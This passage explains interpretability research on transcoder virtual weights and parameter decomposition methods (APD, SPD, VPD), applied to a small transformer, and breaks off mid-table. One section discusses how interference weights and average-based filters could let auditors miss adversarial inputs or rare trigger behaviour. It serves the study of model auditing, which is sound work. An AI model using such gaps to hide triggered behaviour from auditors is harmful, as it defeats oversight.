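The clearest case of interference involves the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in the training text in capitalised paper titles. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so on that text the weight can only take probability away from the right answer. The attention and MLP paths compensate by lowering the logit for "utions". None of the three paths (direct, attention and MLP) ranks "E" first, but all of them give it a fairly high score.

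This strange connection runs from one token to another and doesn't involve the transcoder. A strange connection between features, by contrast, might appear only because the transcoder found the wrong features.

Turner and colleagues score weights on two scales, which correspond to the KL divergence and the change in cross-entropy loss. *Effectiveness* is how much a weight alters the model's predictions, for better or worse. If a is the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits at one position, and p is the list of the model's probabilities there, then

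effectiveness = ½ · average of aᵀFa, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix. Here aᵀFa is simply the variance of the changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. A weight that raised every logit equally would have an effectiveness of zero, as it should, because the softmax cancels such a change. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that goes directly from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, it reduces to

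effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² pⱼ (1 − pⱼ)

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. When a token is present (s = 1), a weight of 2 to a continuation with probability one in a million scores ½ · 4 · 0.000001 = 0.000002. A weight of 1 to a continuation with probability 0.2 scores ½ · 1 · 0.16 = 0.08, which is 40,000 times as much.

A weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, and it is negative for harmful weights. Suppose a weight of 1 raises the logit of a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.2. Without the weight, the loss would be 0.865 nats higher when that token comes next and 0.135 nats lower when another token does, so the weight helps on average if the token follows more than 13.5 per cent of the time. "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight between them can only increase the loss.

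These measurements show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its function. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead, "T" came first and "E" second, both of which follow "IN" in capitalised words. But size is not always misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to fragments of Chinese characters and to the Chinese full stop. These weights are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness changes little.

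The largest weights can be misleading, as in the case of a feature that responds to new lines in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but these roughly cancel with the effect that the same positions have on the feature through attention. Read alone, the large weights would wrongly suggest that the feature depends on how far along a token is. The weight from the new-line token itself is small, and the most effective weights are negative ones from other kinds of blank space. Turner and colleagues used these to explain that attention supplies evidence that the text is code of the right type, while the negative weights stop the feature from responding to blank space that is not a new line.

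Effectiveness only partly separates helpful weights from harmful ones. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights of widely varying effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, and those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training apparently corrects harmful connections that have large effects but leaves many with smaller effects in place.

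The researchers then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 per cent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, from a starting value of 3.38, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Removing weights by size did much more damage. But even after 85 per cent of the 331 million virtual weights were removed, about 50 million remained. When the researchers kept only 1 per cent, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model, performance suffered badly.

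A better filter would probably not help much, because many of the weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent had a positive average helpfulness, which corresponds to about 158 million in the whole model. Most of these help very little. Turner and colleagues added up the individual effects and estimated that 2.43 per cent of all virtual weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. Keeping 99 per cent of the benefit would take 13.6 per cent of the weights, or about 45 million. These estimates are rough because removing many weights together can have a different effect from removing each one alone.

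The method can identify interference, but removing it does not leave a model simple enough to read through. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model is still being described in the wrong units. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and another 1,000 can begin one, and the model has learned that the first group leads to the second. Connecting each token in the first group to each token in the second takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With one unit for each group, it takes 2,000 weights to record which tokens belong to the groups and one more to connect the groups. The transcoder could also be better, since several of its features are polysemantic. They also mention, but did not test, removing virtual weights while training the transcoder, so that each feature learns to depend on only a few earlier ones.

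### Can a safety analysis ignore interference?

If interference weights are noise, researchers could leave them out when studying what a model has learned to do. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that researchers can ignore them when studying alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, but they are not fully convinced and call for serious scrutiny of the claim. They also suggest that a global analysis of a model may be possible only if the claim is true.

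The argument for ignoring interference weights is that training selects for connections that reduce the loss. A harmful aim that influenced the model's behaviour throughout training would need connections with consistent effects, and these should appear among the effective weights. A connection like the one from "IN" to "utions" is a side effect of compression and isn't part of any strategy.

Interference weights are still part of the computation, however, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In the network with three features, for example, suppose feature 1 marks a dangerous request and the three features never occurred together in training. If an attacker writes a request that activates all three with strength 1, each arrives at the later layer with strength 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the danger signal disappears. An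 auditor who had deleted the −0.5 weights as interference would have wrongly concluded that the signal always gets through.

A filter based on effectiveness or helpfulness could also discard connections behind rare behaviour that the model did learn, including the one an auditor most needs to find, because both measures are averages over ordinary text. If a weight changes the loss by 5 nats on a trigger phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens, its average effect is 0.000000005 nats. Turner and colleagues calculate that if all 331 million virtual weights contributed equally to the model's performance, each would account for about three times that amount.

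These objections are weaker if researchers set the interference weights aside without discarding them. Olah and colleagues want to separate these weights from the rest so that analysts can still consult them when relevant, such as when studying how a model responds to an attack. But this requires a reliable way to sort the weights, and even in a one-layer model, measuring the helpfulness of every weight took too much computation.

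## Parameter components, and how they are found

Parameter decomposition divides a network's parameters into parameter components, instead of calculating virtual weights, which can far outnumber the parameters. Each component is a list of numbers, one for each of the network's parameters, and the components add up to the original parameters. Each component should carry out one mechanism, meaning one distinct part of what the network does.

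The thermometer network has a natural decomposition. Leave its biases in place, and list the two weights into the first neuron, then the two into the second, then the two outgoing weights:

network = (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1)

component A = (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0)

component B = (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 1)

For readings of 20 and 17, the network needs only A. If we remove B, the second neuron still outputs zero and the answer is still 2. For readings of 17 and 20, it needs only B. When the readings agree to within a degree, it needs neither.

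In this example each component is one neuron, but a component can include weights from any number of neurons, attention heads and layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the approach, gives the example of a hypothetical network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. A single component could contain all the weights involved. Components can also share a weight. For example, a weight of 0.5 could be the sum of 0.8 from one component and −0.3 from another.

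### The case for dividing the parameters

Transcoders and similar methods replace part of a network with functions of another form, which Bushnaq and colleagues argue makes it hard to relate the resulting explanation to the parameters that do the computing. An engineer can't easily tell from it which weights to edit, or how the network will behave on a different kind of text. The replacement can even perform computations that the original network could not, whereas any selection of parameter components is a possible setting of the original network's parameters. A single parameter-based method also works for both attention layers and MLPs, but activation-based methods have had trouble covering both.

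An explanation is not faulty just because its form differs from that of the weights. The best explanation of modular addition, for example, describes rotations around a circle. A stronger objection to transcoders is that they may lack mechanistic faithfulness, because their standard training rewards only similar outputs. Parameter components must also add up to the real weights. This alone is weak evidence that they are the right components, because there are infinitely many ways to split the weights into a sum. The argument for parameter components therefore depends on what else researchers require of them.

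It also depends on networks being modular, with different parts doing different things on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this, since otherwise there would be no separate parts to find. They also acknowledge that calling the components a real network's true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist.

A more practical objection is that knowing which parameters a network uses is not the same as understanding its computation. Someone who knows that readings of 20 and 17 need only component A still has to work out what A does, including the effect of the ReLU. In a large network, many components may interact at the same neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a short description of the parameters is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and regard finding a general measure of computational simplicity as an open problem.

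### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues ask for four properties. Each excludes a kind of useless decomposition that the others would allow.

- *The components add up to the network's parameters.* Suppose the first thermometer was never the colder one in the examples. Component A alone would then give every correct answer, and the account could leave out the second neuron altogether. This requirement assumes that mechanisms combine by addition, which may not hold in every network.
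- *The network needs few components on any one input.* Two identical components, each containing half of every weight, add up correctly. But the network needs both whenever its output is above zero, so the division separates nothing.
- *Removing the unneeded components, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.* Without this, one could invent a separate component for every training example, choosing its numbers so that it gives the right output on that example. One more component, never needed, would make the total come out right. This is a lookup table, and one could build it without ever looking inside the network.
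- *Each component is simple.* A single component equal to the whole network would satisfy all the other requirements.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the third property mechanistic faithfulness. It requires every set of components that includes the needed ones to give nearly the same output as the full network. The lookup table fails because switching on an unneeded component alongside the needed one changes the answer.

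This property also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose the network needs components 1 and 2 to process one text, and components 2 and 3 to process another. A network made of components 1, 2 and 3 should then work on both texts, because the component that each text doesn't need does no harm. By adding more texts, researchers could in principle gradually explain the whole network.

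### Attribution-based decomposition

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. It leaves the original network unchanged and trains a set of components, each as large as the whole network. Each training step works like this:

1. Estimate how much each component affects the output on each input. This estimate, called an attribution, comes from the gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change in each parameter.
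2. Add up only the components with the highest attributions, and run the network with this sum as its parameters.
3. Adjust the components to reduce three losses: the difference between their total and the real parameters, the difference between the two networks' outputs, and a penalty for complexity.

The complexity penalty is meant to keep the rank of each matrix low. Gradient descent can't reduce the rank directly because the rank is a count of nonzero singular values, and a count has no slope. APD instead raises each singular value to a power between 0 and 1 and sums the results, which gives a smooth approximation to the rank.

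Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the network that stores five features in two dimensions as a pentagon. Its weight matrix has one column for each feature, and a column matters only when its feature is present. The correct components should therefore be five matrices, each containing one of these columns and zeros elsewhere. A singular value decomposition could not find all five, because the weight matrix has rank two.

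APD found all five. Their columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were on average only 89 per cent as long as the true ones. The researchers had to change how they calculated the attributions to get this result, and they describe training in this small network as very brittle. A larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, was easier to decompose.

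A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that approximates 100 functions, computing x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. The network spreads each function over several neurons, and each neuron helps with several functions. APD found a component for each function. To check these components, Braun and colleagues removed half of them at random. The error was usually small when they kept the components for the inputs that were present, and large when they did not. However, some components also contained part of a second function, so removing them increased the error when the input for that function was present. More components mixed two functions when the researchers divided the neurons between two layers.

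APD was impractical for larger networks. Each component needed as much memory as the original network, and researchers had to choose in advance how many components would be active. The results were very sensitive to this number. If it was too high, training spread a single function over several components.

The third problem was that gradients can give very poor estimates of the effect of removing something. In the earlier example of closing a string, a score of 8 put 99.9 per cent of a head's attention on the opening quotation mark. Reducing this score to 0, the same as the scores of the four other tokens, would lower the attention to 20 per cent, but the gradient predicts a drop of only about 1 percentage point.

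### Causal importance and random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method, SPD, saves memory by working with subcomponents, which are much smaller than full components. A subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix and is the outer product UVᵀ of two vectors, so its entry in row i and column j is UᵢVⱼ. Like one term of a singular value decomposition, it takes the dot product of the input with V and outputs U scaled by the result.

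For example, the thermometer network's first matrix, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), is the sum of two subcomponents:

U₁ = (1, 0), V₁ = (1, −1)

U₂ = (0, 1), V₂ = (−1, 1)

The first subcomponent contains the weights into the first neuron, and the second contains those into the second neuron. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but each subcomponent can be stored as only 3,840 numbers. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, so the method can separate features in superposition. Subcomponents that the network always uses together can later form a full component, which may span several layers.

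SPD learns a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input, instead of fixing the number of active subcomponents. Removing any fraction of a subcomponent up to 1 − g should leave the output unchanged. It should therefore be safe to remove all of it if g is 0, up to 5 per cent if g is 0.95, and none if g is 1.

SPD tests these values by removing random amounts. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

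m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask is therefore a random number between g and 1. Training penalises any difference between the outputs of the masked and original networks, which pushes g up for subcomponents that matter. It also penalises g itself, which pushes it down for the others. Because a subcomponent can be partly present even when its g is 0, training can still correct it if that value is wrong. In APD, components outside the selected group received no such correction.

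The earlier example of two nodes that cancel shows why partial and separate removals matter. If subcomponent A adds 5 to a logit and subcomponent B subtracts 5, their combined effect with masks m_A and m_B is

5·m_A − 5·m_B

In the original network both masks are 1, and the effect is 0.

| What stays in the network | m_A | m_B | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
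| Only A | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | −5 |

A test that only removed both subcomponents together would show no change. But if both had g = 0, the masks could also take the values in the last two rows, where the logit changes by 5, enough to turn a probability of 50 per cent into one of 99.3 per cent. If only g_A were 1, B could still be removed, leaving the full effect of A. With both values at 0.8, the logit could still change by as much as 1. Only g_A = 1 and g_B = 1 together rule out any change, so both subcomponents count as important.

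This sense of "important" is broader than the everyday one, since the pair contributes nothing to the final logit. The broader sense is useful because the network carries out both computations, and editing only one of them would change its behaviour.

### What the toy networks showed

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey repeated the APD tests and added harder ones. The percentages compare the average length of the learned columns with that of the true ones.

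| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Found, at 89% of the true length | Found, at 99% |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Found, at 94% | Found, at 101% |
| The same two networks with an extra identity matrix | Failed | Found |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | Found, with some mixing | Found |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, two layers | Found, with more mixing | Found, but with neuron contributions slightly too large |
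| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | Struggled | Found |

The SPD results for two and three layers depended on the random start, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had not yet explained why. SPD's more accurate lengths fit their view that APD's complexity penalty was shrinking the components. SPD has no such penalty because its subcomponents already have a rank of one.

The test with an identity matrix concerns feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary of features replaces one general feature with many narrow ones. A two-dimensional identity matrix passes its input on unchanged and has only two independent directions. A transcoder could nevertheless use 100 features, spaced evenly around a circle, and reproduce the input almost perfectly by activating only the closest one.

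Parameter components cannot do the same. The 100 matching subcomponents would add up to 50 times the identity matrix. Scaling each down by a factor of 50 would correct the total, but each would then pass on only a fiftieth of the input. The network would need all of them, so dividing the matrix more finely would have no benefit. SPD used only two of the 20 subcomponents available for the small identity matrix.

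The network with 100 functions is a less conclusive test than the pentagon. APD had divided its output matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that the network uses together on every input, which makes the whole matrix a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think SPD is right and that APD went wrong because the number of active components was badly chosen. As evidence, they note that SPD's subcomponents match the network's weights more closely. But they also say they were originally unsure what the true mechanisms in this matrix were, so SPD's result can't be checked against a known answer, as it can for the pentagon.

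SPD still needed tuning. If the penalty on g was too weak, one input activated many subcomponents, while too strong a penalty pushed g below 1 even for necessary subcomponents and split the output matrix into too many parts. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced much of this splitting to a programming choice that allowed masks to fall slightly below zero.

### Why random masks were not enough

Larger networks exposed a more serious weakness, which is that random masks rarely come close to the worst case. For example, 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents might include 50 that each add 0.1 to a logit and 50 that each subtract 0.1, so that together they have no effect. With random masks, the gains and losses still mostly cancel, and the logit typically changes by about 0.3. But keeping all the positive subcomponents and removing all the negative ones changes it by 5.

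When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random masks only, a deliberate search could find masks that harmed the predictions more than random masks did. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, because APD was already taken), includes this kind of search in training. They have used it to decompose a small language model.

VPD also predicts causal importance differently from SPD. SPD gave each subcomponent its own tiny network, whose only input was the number V·x. But whether a subcomponent matters can depend on what happens elsewhere in the model, since a later layer may suppress its effect. VPD therefore uses one large transformer that receives the activations from every layer at every position in the text.

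### The algorithm

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to cover. This remainder makes the sum exact throughout training. Its causal importance is always 0, so the masks can remove any part of it. A training step then has five stages:

1. Run the original network on a batch of texts, and record its predictions and the activations that enter each matrix.
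2. Give the activations to the second network, which predicts g for every subcomponent at every position.
3. Calculate masks from m = g + (1 − g)·r, once with random values of r and once with values that an optimiser has chosen to do as much damage as possible.
4. Multiply the subcomponents by their masks, add them up again, and run the network with the resulting matrices. The matrices can differ from one position to the next.
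5. Adjust the vectors U and V and the second network to reduce the total loss.

The optimiser that attacks the decomposition is called the adversary. It adjusts r by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that increases the damage. It can alter subcomponents only within the limits set by g, so it can't alter one with g = 1.

The total loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

L = β₁·L_adversarial + β₂·L_random + β₃·L_importance + β₄·L_frequency + β₅·L_remainder

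The β values set how much each term counts.

- *L_adversarial* is the KL divergence between the original predictions and those with the adversary's masks. It penalises decompositions in which some combination of removals does damage.
- *L_random* is the same divergence with random masks. It keeps training from stalling early on and from concentrating too much on the worst case.
- *L_importance* is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over all positions in the batch. It favours using few subcomponents at a time.
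- *L_frequency* is the sum of gᵖ·log₂(1 + n), averaged in the same way, where n is the total of gᵖ for that subcomponent over the whole batch. It adds an extra cost for subcomponents that matter often.
- *L_remainder* is the average of the squared entries of Δ. It encourages the subcomponents to cover as much of the real weights as possible.

The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so a subcomponent with g = 0.1 contributes 0.01 to L_importance at the start and about 0.4 at the end. By then, the sum is closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance. Starting with the higher power makes training easier.

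The frequency term is necessary because a rank-one subcomponent can still do more than one thing. For example, the thermometer network's first matrix, split into two subcomponents above, could also be written as a single outer product with U = (1, −1) and V = (1, −1). This subcomponent would drive the first neuron when x₁ − x₂ is positive and the second when it is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in some of their decompositions, where one subcomponent seemed to have two unrelated functions depending on the sign of V·x.

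Suppose a batch has three pairs of readings in which the first thermometer is more than a degree warmer, three in which the second is, and none that need both subcomponents. Then g is 1 six times for the single subcomponent and three times for each of the two separate ones. The total is six either way, so L_importance is the same. But before averaging, L_frequency is 6·log₂7 ≈ 16.8 for the single subcomponent and 2·3·log₂4 = 12 for the pair, so training now favours the split.

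Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by the number of bits needed to store a subcomponent. They argue that a subcomponent that matters more often must be stored more precisely, because errors in it do more harm. They say they chose the formula largely because it worked in experiments, and they aren't confident it is the best.

### How strong should the adversary be?

An adversary with complete freedom would reject some good decompositions. When features are in superposition, mechanisms that a network isn't using still add a little interference to its output. In the example with 100 subcomponents, the contributions of 0.1 could be such interference, with signs that vary randomly between inputs. An adversary free to choose new masks for each input could always make the interference add up to 5, even though it normally cancels.

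To avoid this, VPD limits how closely the adversary can fit its choices to one input. In the final evaluation, the adversary must use the same values of r on every text in a batch, so masks that exploit random signs in one text should have little effect on average in the others. The adversary can still expose the flaw if the same 50 subcomponents push the logit up in every text. During training, each place in the batch has its own values of r, but these carry over from one batch to the next, so the adversary has little opportunity to tailor them to any one text.

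Bushnaq and colleagues do not have a fully satisfying rule for how well a decomposition must withstand removing components. They suggest judging it by the removals people would actually make. Someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, needs the rest of the model to keep working after that deletion and others like it, but not after every possible combination of deletions. This standard is reasonable for editing but less reassuring for an audit, because an auditor may not know in advance which combinations matter.

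The network that predicts g is also a concern, because the decomposition relies on it to identify when each subcomponent matters, and a researcher who wants a readable rule still has to infer one from examples. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, the network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model they decomposed. It can't add computations of its own to the masked model, because it only sets the limits within which the masks may vary, and the adversary tests those limits.

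### From subcomponents to components

VPD's training produces subcomponents, so a separate program has to group them into full components. It starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges those that tend to be important at the same positions. For k groups, it tries to reduce

sum over groups of s·(log₂k + α·size)

where s is the number of positions at which the group matters and size is the number of subcomponents in it. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one group out of k, and α sets the cost of having to examine larger groups. With 1,024 groups and α = 10, merging two equally common subcomponents pays off if each is important in more than two-thirds of the cases where the other is.

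This method compares the importance of subcomponents only at the same position in a text, so it can fail to group an induction head's query and key subcomponents, which may act at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

Grouping subcomponents after training also makes the adversary's test stricter than necessary. Suppose two subcomponents cancel each other out and belong to one component. On an input where that component is unimportant, the test should only require that both can be removed together. But the adversary can remove either one alone, so training has to mark both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes substantial problems in practice. They suggest that future methods could learn the groups during training and let the adversary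 remove only whole components.

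## What parameter decomposition has found in language models

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on text and code from the Pile, a public dataset. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention blocks and MLPs, which hold about 28 million of the parameters. They did not decompose the embedding matrix, which holds the rest and is also used for unembedding.

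The decomposition could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 have a causal importance above zero at a given position in a text.

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Important at an average position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The decomposition does not compress the model much, if at all. Each subcomponent takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to store, so the subcomponents in use take between 15 and 38 million in total, compared with 28 million for the original matrices. The advantage is that only about 2 per cent of these subcomponents matter at any one position.

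### What the subcomponents respond to

Many subcomponents respond to a recognisable kind of text. In the second layer's attention block, one value subcomponent responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another to words for times and places, such as "December" and "South". An output subcomponent responds to titles and introductions, particularly of scientific papers. Some key subcomponents matter only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of which words appear there.

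Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, wrote short labels for the 10,000 most frequently important subcomponents, using up to 30 examples of each. The labels are fallible. Those for two query subcomponents leave out their response to position, and one label is only a note that there is no clear pattern.

To compare subcomponents with transcoder features, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model sets of passages in which all but one activated the same unit, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Subcomponents scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. They defend this cut-off by noting that it hardly changes how well the decomposed model predicts text. The test measures only whether the passages have something in common, so a subcomponent can score well without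 anyone understanding what it does with them.

### One query-key pair in several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time. Many language models have a "previous token head", which attends mainly to the token just before the current one. In this model it is one of six heads in the second layer, and it places about 60 per cent of its attention on that token. But other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, and VPD traces this behaviour to a single pair of subcomponents that all of them share.

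A query or key subcomponent has one vector V, which reads from the residual stream, and a vector U with a separate section for each head. Each head's attention score is therefore a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents. For head h, one pair contributes

(V_q·x) · (V_k·x′) · (U_qʰ · R_d U_kʰ)

Here x is the residual stream at the current position, x′ is the residual stream d tokens earlier, and R_d is a rotation. The rotation comes from the model's rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The last factor contains only weights and the distance d, so researchers can calculate it without any text.

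An invented example shows how this can produce a preference for recent tokens. Suppose that a head has only two dimensions, that the rotation is 30 degrees per token, and that the two U vectors have length 1 and line up exactly at a distance of one token. If V_q·x and V_k·x′ are both 3 everywhere, the pair contributes:

| Distance in tokens | Last factor | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
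| 0 | 0.87 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

If these are the only five positions and no other pair contributes, the softmax gives the previous token 62 per cent of the attention. With a single rotation speed, the pattern would repeat every 12 tokens. The real heads have 128 dimensions that rotate at many speeds, so their scores need not repeat this way.

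In the real model, the query subcomponent (number 316) is important at 96.7 per cent of positions and the key subcomponent (number 329) at 99.8 per cent. The preference therefore applies to almost any text. In several heads, the calculated interaction between them is strongest at short distances.

Bushnaq and colleagues then tested the explanation by ablation. They removed the layer's query subcomponents one at a time, and only removing number 316 caused a large drop in attention to recent tokens. Removing just this pair's contribution from the scores eliminated that attention in every head where it was moderate or strong. This is good evidence that the pair causes the behaviour, and that an account of the previous token head alone would be incomplete.

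The reason the model spreads the job over several heads is less certain. The heads' value and output matrices mostly overlap no more than random matrices would, which weakly suggests that each head moves different information. If so, the heads could together carry more information than a single head can.

In a second behaviour, the same query subcomponent interacts with a key subcomponent that is important at 16 per cent of positions, mainly on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads.

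Another query subcomponent shows why causal importance and activation can differ. It activates strongly on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". This is because it matches two key subcomponents that respond to those words. Neither responds to "she", so removing the query subcomponent after "she" changes almost nothing. The matching is crude, and a verb late in a text can make the model attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

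### Pronouns and brackets

To explain one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed but learn new causal importances, which only have to preserve that prediction. They then use gradients to estimate how strongly each remaining subcomponent directly affects the later ones.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6 per cent. The procedure keeps 150 subcomponents, and two routes through them contribute most:

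- *Gender.* At "princess", subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to words associated with women, among other things. The fourth layer's attention block moves this information to "lost", through key and query subcomponents that are almost always important.
- *Grammar.* At "lost", subcomponents in the first and third layers' MLPs respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

When the researchers removed the last subcomponent of the gender route from the full model, its top prediction changed to "his".

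They also searched for a smaller circuit by setting each mask to its causal importance, with no random or adversarial masks. Only six subcomponents remained, nearly all from the same two routes. The table gives the probability of "her" for both circuits.

| Masks | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest values allowed | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Random | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| Adversarial | 44.3% | under 0.05% |

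By the first two measures, the six subcomponents predict "her" better than the full model does. They even work for "The lady lost". But the full model also contains computations that favour other words, and the six cannot suppress them, so they seem sufficient only when these competing computations are absent or weakened. Drori found something similar when he pruned weight-sparse models. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the problem to affect any method that selects parts of a network without an adversarial test, including those used in much of the earlier work on circuits.

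For "The prince lost", the model gives "his" a probability of 51.2 per cent, and 95 of the original 150 subcomponents reappear at the same positions. The six-subcomponent circuit for this sentence also predicts "his" after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses male pronouns by default. The circuit is weak evidence for that because it fails the adversarial test. The ablation in the full model, which also led to "his", is stronger evidence.

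Their other case is the text `< u , v`, after which the model gives `>` a probability of 54.7 per cent. This time 158 subcomponents remain, and the main steps are:

1. The second layer's attention block moves information about the opening bracket to the position of `v`. It does so partly through the pair that attends to recent tokens, and partly through the pair that attends to boundaries.
2. This information helps to activate a query in the third layer that matches the keys of opening brackets and similar marks. The attention block then brings over more detail about which kind of bracket is open.
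3. MLP subcomponents in the third and fourth layers raise the logit of `>`.

Ablations in the full model support the second step. Removing the third layer's attention output subcomponents at `v` lowered the probability of `>` from 54.7 to 2 per cent, but raised that of a round closing bracket from 7.9 to 27.9 per cent. The model still predicted a closing bracket of some kind, but had lost the information about which one.

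The string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a weight-sparse model had 12 nodes, and one could follow its whole computation. Here the researchers traced only the strongest routes. Their graphs also record how strongly one subcomponent affects another on a particular text, but not the function connecting them, so a graph alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output.

### Changing emoticons by hand

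If the subcomponents are real working parts, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that it would continue ":" with "o" instead of ")". This is difficult because most colons and semicolons aren't part of emoticons, and the change shouldn't affect how the model treats those.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its output vector. If u is the unembedding vector for "o", scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

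W′ = W − (U + α·u)Vᵀ

This removes the old piece UVᵀ and adds −α·uVᵀ. The minus sign is needed because V·x is negative at the start of an emoticon. With α = 3 and V·x = −4, for example, the new piece adds −3·(−4) = 12 units in the direction of "o".

The edit worked as intended but also changed other predictions. To judge these side effects, the researchers compared the edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They trained LoRAs on either 10 or 947 examples to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and to keep the surrounding predictions unchanged.

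| Comparison | Side effects within 20 tokens of an emoticon | Side effects in text generally |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 10 examples | Smaller than the hand edit | Larger than the hand edit |
| LoRA with 947 examples | Smaller than the hand edit | Smaller than the hand edit |

Conventional training did better once it had enough examples. Some of the hand edit's side effects may arise because the new vector passes through another layer before it reaches the output. Bushnaq and colleagues used the first readable edit they tried and expect that other edits would work better. But they picked emoticons because the model seemed to have subcomponents devoted to them, so most behaviours would probably be harder to edit.

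The researchers suggest that hand edits may be most useful when labelled examples are scarce. Their comparison partly supports this, because they used the decomposition to find the LoRAs' training examples, selecting positions where the emoticon subcomponent was important. Although emoticons are easy to find without the decomposition, a behaviour with no fixed spelling would not be.

### How well the subcomponents reproduce the model

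These case studies cover a tiny part of what the model does. A broader check is to run it on ordinary text with many subcomponents removed. The runs in the next table leave out the remainder Δ, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents do not cover. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
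|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, with importances as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase of 0.13 to 0.31 nats takes the model back to where it was after roughly 8 to 27 per cent of its training. The last column makes small errors look large, because losses fall slowly late in training. Even the increase from 2.71 to 2.72 corresponds to almost a fifth of the training. The only other result Bushnaq and colleagues found to compare with theirs was 10 per cent on the same measure, from replacing a single layer's activations in GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. GPT-4's training may have been more or less efficient than their model's.

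The results with adversarial masks are worse, and they deteriorate quickly as the adversary takes more steps to choose the masks.

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
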